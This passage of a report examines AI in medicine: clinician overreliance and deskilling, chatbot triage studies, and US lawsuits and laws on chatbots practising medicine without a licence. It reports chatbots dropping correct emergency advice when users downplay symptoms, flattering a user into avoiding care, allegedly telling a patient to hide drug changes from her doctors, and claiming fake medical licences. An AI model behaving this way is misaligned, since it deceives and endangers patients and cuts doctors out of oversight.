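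The planted errors may also have made the method look more effective than it is. Researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's text, and a second model can often spot a mistake that someone has added by hand. A real error might be one that GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, would rate as correct. Models trained on similar material can also make the same errors, and would then rate a wrong answer highly. A doctor who has learned to rely on the light would be less likely to check that answer, so the cue could replace one kind of overreliance with another.

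The other common proposal is to have the AI explain its reasoning, which is meant to let doctors find flaws in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. The other two formats did not clearly improve it.

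When GPT-4's leading diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw either the bare answer or step-by-step reasoning. Seeing the reasoning therefore did not make them better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and in 75% when it gave a bare answer. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The poor result for lists is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

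Dratsch suggested to RSNA that making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions could also reduce the bias, which fits the simulator results for students better than those for pilots. Warning lights could strengthen accountability more practically by creating a record. A doctor who followed a recommendation under a red light would find it hard to argue later that nothing had seemed wrong. Boards and insurers are starting to need such evidence. According to a September 2026 article by Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, and the UK's medical regulator has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, with a better reason than that the AI made it.

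### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

All these safeguards depend on the doctor's ability to do the work unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether that ability declines once AI becomes routine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics were part of a trial in which the software was on or off depending on the date, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

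The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, performed them all. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

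The study was not randomised, and the two sets of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not rule out other differences, and for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were too rare for a firm comparison.

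Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill, and a change of habit seems at least as likely. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the screen when AI was assisting, and infer that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching. Doctors who carry that habit into examinations without AI will miss more, but they might recover quickly once they notice.

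van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give their attention to something else, such as inspecting areas that are hard to see. On this view the change becomes dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a reasonable general point, but Budzyń and colleagues did not report any compensating improvement in the unaided examinations.

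In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials. They also suggest that trials favouring AI may overstate its benefit if doctors in the comparison groups had already used the software and their unaided performance had suffered as a result. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign about doctors' skills. The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, but it is too weak to show that AI erodes it.

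### What a licence would certify

Patients and courts assume that a licensed doctor can do the work without help, even though the doctor may have passed the licensing test decades ago and licensed doctors have never been equally skilled. Budzyń and colleagues cite a large trial in which about a quarter of colonoscopists fell short of the recommended detection rate. Human review of AI also depends on the assumption that doctors can work without help, because a doctor who has stopped searching for polyps will not notice one that the software missed.

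A decline of the size seen in Poland would be hard to detect through existing forms of accountability. In 1,000 unaided examinations, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients. None of the 60 would know, and someone who developed cancer years later could hardly prove that a doctor would have seen the growth before the decline. A licensing board would also have little evidence. The 19 doctors each performed an average of about 34 unaided examinations after the software arrived. A doctor would find adenomas in about eight of those patients at the new rate and about ten at the old rate, a difference too small to justify discipline. If all doctors declined together, the standard of care could also fall.

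Measuring performance regularly would work better than waiting for complaints. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the software off. Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same kind of practice for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to work without AI. A licensing body could make such an audit a condition of renewal. *Augmentation or erosion?* also proposes testing unassisted competence, but cautions that nobody has yet validated such testing as a measure of safety.

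A board that adopted the audit would have to decide what to do with a doctor who does well with the software and poorly without it. If the software is always running and rarely misses anything, refusing to renew that doctor's licence could deprive patients of a good service. But if the doctor's signature is meant to protect patients from the software's mistakes, the board would need to judge the doctor by the unaided score.

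## People who ask a chatbot instead of a doctor

A licensing board can test how well doctors work without software, but the test doesn't help a patient who never sees a doctor. Survey estimates of how many Americans ask chatbots about their health are now fairly consistent, but it is much less clear how many of them do so instead of seeing a doctor.

### How many people ask, and how many then skip the doctor

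In June 2026, 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for at least one health-related reason, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A few months earlier, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% had asked an AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. A second KFF (2026) poll found that 29% used AI for health questions at least once a month, up from about 17% two years before.

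Many people who ask a chatbot about their health also see a doctor. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% for research afterwards. Pew found that 22% of all adults use chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from their doctor. The doctor is still accountable for that diagnosis. The 15% of adults who use a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor at all are more likely to skip the visit.

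Gallup came closest to measuring how many people use AI instead of seeing a doctor. Of the recent users, 14% said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high because Gallup's partner West Health (2026) estimates that only about 66 million people have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

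Gallup's 14% is a better estimate of how often AI replaces a doctor's visit than the higher rates implied by KFF's first poll, although it depends on people's own account of why they stayed away. In the KFF poll, only 58% of people who had asked an AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Since 29% of adults had asked about physical health, roughly 12% of all adults asked and then did not follow up. But KFF did not ask whether they would otherwise have gone, and the most common topic in Gallup's survey was nutrition and exercise, which few people book an appointment to discuss. Some of the visits that people in Gallup's survey skipped were probably unnecessary. Others may have mattered a great deal, and several users or their families have sued over chatbot advice, according to Tanatarova's *How to use AI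 safely for your own healthcare* (2026).

Patients who use a chatbot to prepare for a visit still see a doctor, but the chatbot can affect the care they receive. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a large experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot before their outpatient visits. Access changed the care that doctors provided, and part of the effect seemed to persist in visits months later. Preparation may also help patients use their time with the doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used a chatbot designed for this more often felt ready for their appointment than people who used an ordinary one. But every group had a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether preparing with AI is better than preparing without it.

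### Where the conversation goes wrong

Skipping a doctor's visit is most dangerous when the chatbot gave bad advice or the patient misunderstood good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led experiment on both problems with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

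Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
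| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbots alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot did about as well at choosing the level of care, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, just under half of the other group would have done so.

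On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of 30 transcripts reviewed, the first message was incomplete. The models could also give different advice after small changes in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

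A larger loss, of at least 34 percentage points, came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbot suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

Overreliance does not explain this result well, because many participants had a right answer on the screen and did not use it. The experiment also compared chatbots with search engines, not with doctors. A doctor can make up for an incomplete first message by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Someone who skips the doctor loses both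 that questioning and an adviser who can be held to account.

### Tests of newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and current models. Tests of newer systems mostly use written cases or simulated patients, and simulated patients can make a chatbot look safer than it is. When Bean's team had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did badly on different scenarios from real people.

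Chatbots have made serious errors even in tests that use written cases, where a confused user can't be the cause. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined how well OpenAI's health product judged the urgency of a problem. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the product underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. A later comparison of three models, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, had more encouraging results. GPT-5.5 did best, and all three models answered many patient questions about breathing problems accurately and safely. But all three sometimes underestimated urgency, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

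Newer models can also give up a correct answer under pressure. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy at first, but were prone to recommend less urgent care once the user played the symptom down. ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms.

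*SIM-UT* adds that developers are unlikely to learn of this failure from their users, who tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Someone who hopes to avoid a trip to hospital will probably find the reassurance helpful. A doctor may also be tempted to reassure, but has a duty of care and could lose their licence over bad advice.

### How often AI advice could cause severe harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested the quality of AI advice when a doctor asks for it. They built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They then made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the answer.

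A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, judged 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. A model could make a severe error by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something essential.

A later update to the study added 2026 models. Across 20 notable language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and calling in an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with medicines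 to reduce the reaction.

That was an unusually visible mistake, because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a patient can hardly notice.

Wu and colleagues also compared the models with 101 US generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, much as the Oxford participants ignored correct suggestions.

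The comparison probably makes the doctors look somewhat worse than they are. An AI grader marked the plans against the panel's ratings and often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it, and a busy doctor may not write down all routine advice or follow-up. The result is still strong evidence that a good model can write a fuller plan than a generalist on a specialist's question. It does not show that a patient would get equally good advice from the model, because a doctor had already selected and recorded the facts in each case.

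### When the alternative is no advice

As a baseline for AI advice, Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical answer that recommended nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated. Specialists are scarce in many places, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect AI may be inaction. The same is true for someone who cannot see any doctor, and that person does not lose an accountable adviser by asking a chatbot.

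Some people use AI for health advice because they cannot see a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit and 16% because they could not reach a provider. Among those in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% could not pay, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Others could perhaps have seen a provider but chose not to. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that 27% did not want to pay for a visit, and Raynes and Maese found that 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

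However, lack of access explains only a minority of the use. Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. KFF found that 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason, while 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider.

The 37% figure also overstates what AI can do for people without a doctor. Many of the right actions in NOHARM were tests, prescriptions and referrals, which a patient usually cannot arrange alone. Someone who learns from a chatbot that they need a urine test and an antibiotic still has to find a clinician to order them. People without a chatbot also usually have other sources of help. The Oxford participants who had the internet but no chatbot did at least as well as those with one.

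People with poor access to care may get worse advice. The simulated users in *SIM-UT* played down their symptoms partly by mentioning the cost of a wasted trip or the difficulty of reaching a clinic. Someone who lives far from a hospital or has no insurance has more reason to mention these obstacles. If a chatbot softens its advice in response, it could discourage the patients who already see doctors least from seeking care.

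Current surveys cannot show whether chatbots mainly replace doctor visits or mainly help people without a doctor who would otherwise get no advice. A better survey would ask people who did not see a doctor whether they could have, and what they would have done without AI. An even better test would be an experiment in which researchers give chatbot access to a random half of a large group and count everyone's visits in their medical records. If chatbots mainly replace doctors, visits should fall among people who have insurance and a regular doctor. If chatbots mainly help people without a doctor, visits among those with insurance and a regular doctor should hold steady. Visits could also rise if chatbots send people to the doctor too readily.

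The researchers would then need to check for serious illnesses that doctors diagnosed late, to tell which visits people could safely have skipped. *Directional AI Advice* shows such an experiment is feasible. But it offered the chatbot before outpatient visits, so it provides little evidence about people who would never have booked a visit.

### Whether to defer to a more reliable AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether people should simply believe a chatbot if it becomes more accurate than the doctors they could see. Lange starts from the idea of an epistemic authority, someone you rightly recognise as much better placed than you to find the truth in some field, and as able and willing to help you find it. Patients treat doctors this way. Lange argues that some AI systems could also qualify, if what matters is an adviser's reliability and not whether it has beliefs.

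The case for complete deference is known as the track-record argument. Suppose an adviser answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your errors are unrelated. In 1,000 questions, you will disagree 320 times, and the adviser will be right in 285 of those cases. Unless you can tell which 35 you are right about, giving weight to your own judgment will make you less accurate. Lange calls the AI version of this view AI preemptionism, because the AI's answer replaces your reasons instead of adding to them.

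Lange rejects the view that users should replace their own reasons with an AI's answer. The answer may not account for something the user knows, and the AI's good record can lead the user to assume that it does. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns the listener, but AI systems give fewer such signs. Someone who sets aside their own reasons and accepts an unexplained answer also no longer understands why they believe it.

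Lange would have users treat the AI's answer as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but hold back or think again in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
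- The user has a reason that the AI probably did not consider.

This is closer to complete deference than it seems, because a user who finds none of these problems is still supposed to accept the answer. But Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard. Medical imaging tools with a narrow purpose and thorough clinical testing come closest.

Patients face an extra difficulty because they need to judge a chatbot by how well people do when they use it. In the Oxford experiment, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. A high score on a medical exam is therefore a poor reason for a patient to defer to a chatbot.

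Lange's exceptions are also hard for a layperson to apply. The patient who wanted to stop a beta blocker would have to know that heart disease changed the answer, and notice that the chatbot had not taken it into account. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a very small test in which five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. Disagreement from another authority is probably the easiest warning for a patient to recognise, but the patient would have to ask a doctor to find out whether the doctor disagrees.

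Even if a patient is right to defer to a chatbot, that does not give them an accountable adviser. Lange treats accountability as a separate, moral reason for human oversight.

However, reliability can replace part of what a licence provides. Independent testing could show that an AI is competent, perhaps better than a licence shows that a doctor is, because researchers can test a model on a thousand cases far more easily than they can test every doctor that way. But a good test score does not compensate anyone for harm or create a duty of loyalty. Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI advice, but this seems too generous to commercial chatbots, whose developers have an interest in keeping users satisfied.

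Lange also wants human users to keep "ultimate epistemic responsibility" and to step in when the AI is wrong. It is reasonable to ask this of a doctor who uses AI, but a patient alone with a chatbot can seldom do it.

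## Lawsuits accusing chatbots of practising medicine without a licence

A patient who relies only on a chatbot has no licensed adviser to sue if the advice is wrong. In 2026 several patients and bereaved families sued OpenAI, accusing it of practising medicine without a licence. Pennsylvania's medical board made the same accusation in a suit against Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI. If courts agree, developers could become answerable under state laws against quackery, without new laws on AI.

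### What the law reserves for doctors

Every US state bans unlicensed medical practice, although the definitions vary. The bans usually cover both doing a doctor's work and claiming to be a doctor. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an illness without a licence. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, as quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), forbids practising medicine, or offering to practise it, without a valid licence.

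These bans do not cover general information. Anyone may write that people with heart disease should not suddenly stop taking a beta blocker. Telling one patient to halve the dose this week is different, because it requires a judgment about that patient's condition, which the patient usually can't check. A concurring opinion in *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 US Supreme Court case about investment newsletters, applied a similar distinction to professions in general. On that view, people practise a profession when they take on a client's affairs and exercise judgment about the client's own circumstances, while publishing advice for readers they have never met is free speech.

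A chatbot's developer offers one model to the whole public, as a publisher would, but the chatbot writes each answer in response to what one user has typed.

State authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing licensing laws. In Pennsylvania the medical board or a state commissioner can ask a court for an injunction without having to show that anyone was injured. Prosecutors can bring charges where unlicensed practice is a crime. Injured patients usually have to make the accusation as part of another claim. In California they often use the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue if they have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice. A court can then stop the practice and order the business to return money, but it can't award damages for an injury, which patients have to seek through claims such as negligence or product liability.

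A missing licence does not prove that the advice was bad. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court considered the case of a woman who became paralysed after a chiropractor without a medical licence treated her. It ruled that the missing licence was not itself evidence of negligence, but that the chiropractor had to meet the standards of those who lawfully offered such treatment. New York later changed its law so that practising medicine without a licence counts as evidence of negligence. A finding that ChatGPT practised medicine might therefore help an injured user most by persuading a court to judge its advice by a doctor's standard of care.

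### The claims against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 22 July 2026. According to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Winters alleges that in 2025 he asked ChatGPT about bouts of dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. Over hundreds of messages, it allegedly recommended extreme rest and told him the problem would not be urgent until he had had eight to ten episodes. It praised his "recliner-based micro-recovery". In July a blood clot blocked a major artery in his lung and nearly killed him, and one of his doctors allegedly blamed the immobility. Winters says ChatGPT suggested seeing a doctor only once, in one of the first conversations.

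The complaint makes eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Winters. He also argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly, so that it flattered him and used his religious beliefs to keep him talking. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* notes that he was using GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for telling users what they want to hear.

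OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The company also says GPT-4o had safeguards to recognise users in a medical crisis and steer them towards professional help. If so, a court will probably ask why the safeguards failed to help Winters. That is a question about product design, and the court could answer it without deciding whether ChatGPT practised medicine.

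The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that Winters wants damages and the suspension of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI released that product in January 2026, months after his illness. His lawyers cite research on emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, but that research is weak evidence about the older model he used.

The Next Web repeats a description of the case as the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice, but the family in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* had already sued over an overdose in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses to a user named Sam. The family is suing for wrongful death, among other claims, and wants OpenAI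 to pause its healthcare-related products.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026). He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT, and says OpenAI broke California law. His case will probably be harder to prove than Winters's, because OpenAI can argue that he knowingly rejected professional advice and that his mental health might have worsened anyway.

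Another suit from October closely resembles the beta-blocker example. Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. The complaint says she went from 400 milligrams a day to none. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

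Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If that is true, it damaged professional accountability more than a skipped appointment would have, because her doctors were still responsible for her treatment but did not know what it was. Etkin and Joralemon propose that clinicians ask patients about chatbot advice, but this would not help much if the chatbot had told the patient to hide it.

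No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's advice to any of these people was medical practice. The plaintiffs may not need such a ruling, because OpenAI could be liable for a defective product or for negligence even if a chatbot can't legally practise medicine. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law. According to National Law Review, the insurer's claim over meritless court filings likewise does not depend on whether a chatbot can practise law.

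### "Emilie" and the false licence number

Without waiting for a patient to be injured, Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, set up a task force of 12 employees in February 2026 to look for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. It also opened a hotline and a complaint form for "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot", which had brought in 18 complaints by May, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026). The task force's remit also covers licensed professionals who use companion chatbots inappropriately.

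On 1 May, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose site lets users create and talk to chatbot characters. According to the complaint, a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor". When asked about Pennsylvania, the chatbot claimed to be licensed there and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

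The Pennsylvania Department of State argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character talk to the public while claiming to be a licensed doctor. This argument avoids the question of whether software can break a licensing law. It would also make the company answerable for what its characters say, even characters that users created.

The state wants a court order to stop the conduct. Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's administration says it is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor. Character.AI declined to comment on the suit but told White that it already warned users that its characters are not real and that their statements should be treated as fiction. The court does not appear to have ruled.

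A month later Spotlight PA (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, ran a similar test. Its reporter described symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences and gave false licence numbers when asked. The test shows that the problem extends beyond Character.AI, but it does not measure how often users are misled. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) explains that the reporter sometimes had to write a description to create a doctor character. Users who do this are unlikely to mistake the character for a real doctor, but those who find Emilie in a search have less reason for doubt.

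The television station WNEP reported that a chatbot gave it the licence number of an actual doctor, according to a list of press coverage from the Shapiro Administration. A user who checked the number would have found a genuine licence, so the check would not have revealed that the chatbot was unlicensed. The user might later have complained to the board about a doctor who had nothing to do with the advice.

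### New state laws

Pennsylvania is relying on a law that predates chatbots. Other states have written rules specifically for AI, and these differ in what they forbid and who can enforce them.

| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who can act on a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 489 | Wording or features that imply a licensed person is providing an AI system's health advice | Companies that develop or deploy the AI | Health licensing boards | In force since January 2026 |
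| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Anyone offering therapy to the public, and licensed therapists | The state's professional regulator, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
| New York, Senate Bill 7263 | Substantive chatbot advice that would be criminal unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Companies that own or operate chatbots | People harmed by the advice | Proposed |

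California's law fits the Emilie case most closely, but it came too late to cover Winters and Rosenthal, who both fell ill in 2025. The Turner-Scott family cites it in their suit, but because the law leaves enforcement to licensing boards, they may have to persuade the court that private citizens can rely on it too.

Illinois goes beyond restricting professional titles and bans AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six other states with bans: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Under the Illinois act, therapists may use AI to draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve it, which keeps a licensed person answerable. But the act can't ensure that they read the draft carefully, and a regulator would struggle to detect a nominal review. The act may not cover general-purpose chatbots, because it exempts public self-help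 material that does not purport to offer therapy.

Only the New York bill is mainly about compensating people who have been harmed. It covers several licensed professions, including law, and a company could not avoid liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine.

### A chatbot that admits it is no doctor

If Pennsylvania wins and Character Technologies stops its characters from claiming licences, Emilie could still discuss depression and medication with a sad and tired user. Nobody would be any more answerable than before if that advice harmed someone. Winters's case shows the limits of a ban on titles more clearly. He does not seem to have thought that ChatGPT held a licence, and he allegedly trusted it because it sounded expert and seemed to know him.

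Bans on false titles are still worthwhile. A licence number is useful to the public only if people can rely on it, and chatbots that invent numbers or use those of real doctors make that harder. Such bans are also easy to obey, since a chatbot is just as useful when it doesn't pretend to be a psychiatrist.

A disclaimer may protect the developer more than the user. Character.AI's warnings apply to every character, but Emilie claimed to hold a licence when asked directly, and a user who reads both might reasonably believe the more specific statement. The Shapiro Administration wants companion chatbots to repeat the warning, but this may not help much, since a permanent "Verify" label did not reduce errors in the cockpit experiments.

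Disclosing the lack of a licence usually doesn't make it lawful to do a doctor's work either. California makes a partial exception for practitioners of alternative medicine, who may treat clients without a medical licence if they disclose this in writing and the client signs an acknowledgement. The exception doesn't cover certain acts, including prescribing drugs and recommending that a client stop taking a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed. It is unclear whether a court would apply the exception to software. If it did, a disclaimer might cover a chatbot's suggestions about sleep or diet, but probably not the schedule that Wan allegedly followed to stop taking her epilepsy drug.

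Free-speech law makes it harder to regulate advice than titles, because falsely claiming to hold a licence is close to fraud. A recent ruling gives states some support. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Pennsylvania upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a licence from the state to consult patients there by video or phone. The judges noted that governments have regulated medicine for centuries, and they declined to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

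Those doctors had patients, though, and OpenAI can argue that it only offers information to the public. Haupt's view that the Constitution broadly protects wrong medical advice outside a professional relationship would help the company. The reasoning in *Lowe* might help Winters, since ChatGPT allegedly applied its advice to his own symptoms over hundreds of messages. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not prepared to call it speech at an early stage of that case.

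The suits could also deprive people of good advice. Suspending ChatGPT Health, as Winters asks, would affect every user, including those who can't afford a doctor. They could still search the web, and the Oxford participants did at least as well that way as with the chatbots of 2024, but newer chatbots may be more useful.

A rule that limited chatbots to general information could make them more dangerous. By his account, Winters needed someone to tell him that his symptoms required hospital care, which is advice about one person's condition. Under such a rule, a chatbot might have listed common causes of dizziness and left him to choose among them, a task at which the Oxford participants did little better than chance. A developer worried about liability under the New York bill might also make its chatbot refuse to answer rather than urge someone to seek care.

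A developer can't solve the problem by applying for a medical licence, because states license individual people, although Utah has waived some of its rules for an AI service that renews prescriptions. It is probably more practical to make developers pay when careless design leads to harmful advice, however the chatbot is described. Winters's lawyers want courts to judge chatbots by the standard of a licensed physician. That would give injured users a familiar test and allow a developer to defend advice that a competent doctor might also have given. States could add a narrow ban on the most dangerous kinds of advice, such as telling someone to stop a prescribed drug without consulting the prescriber. The ban would still allow a chatbot to tell a man with a blood clot to go to hospital.

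## Utah's AI prescription renewals and its medical licensing board

Utah took almost the opposite approach to Pennsylvania. In October 2025 it agreed not to enforce parts of its licensing law against Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials call this the first state-approved programme in which an AI can legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. The state also tried to settle who would be responsible for the AI's mistakes without waiting for a court to decide.

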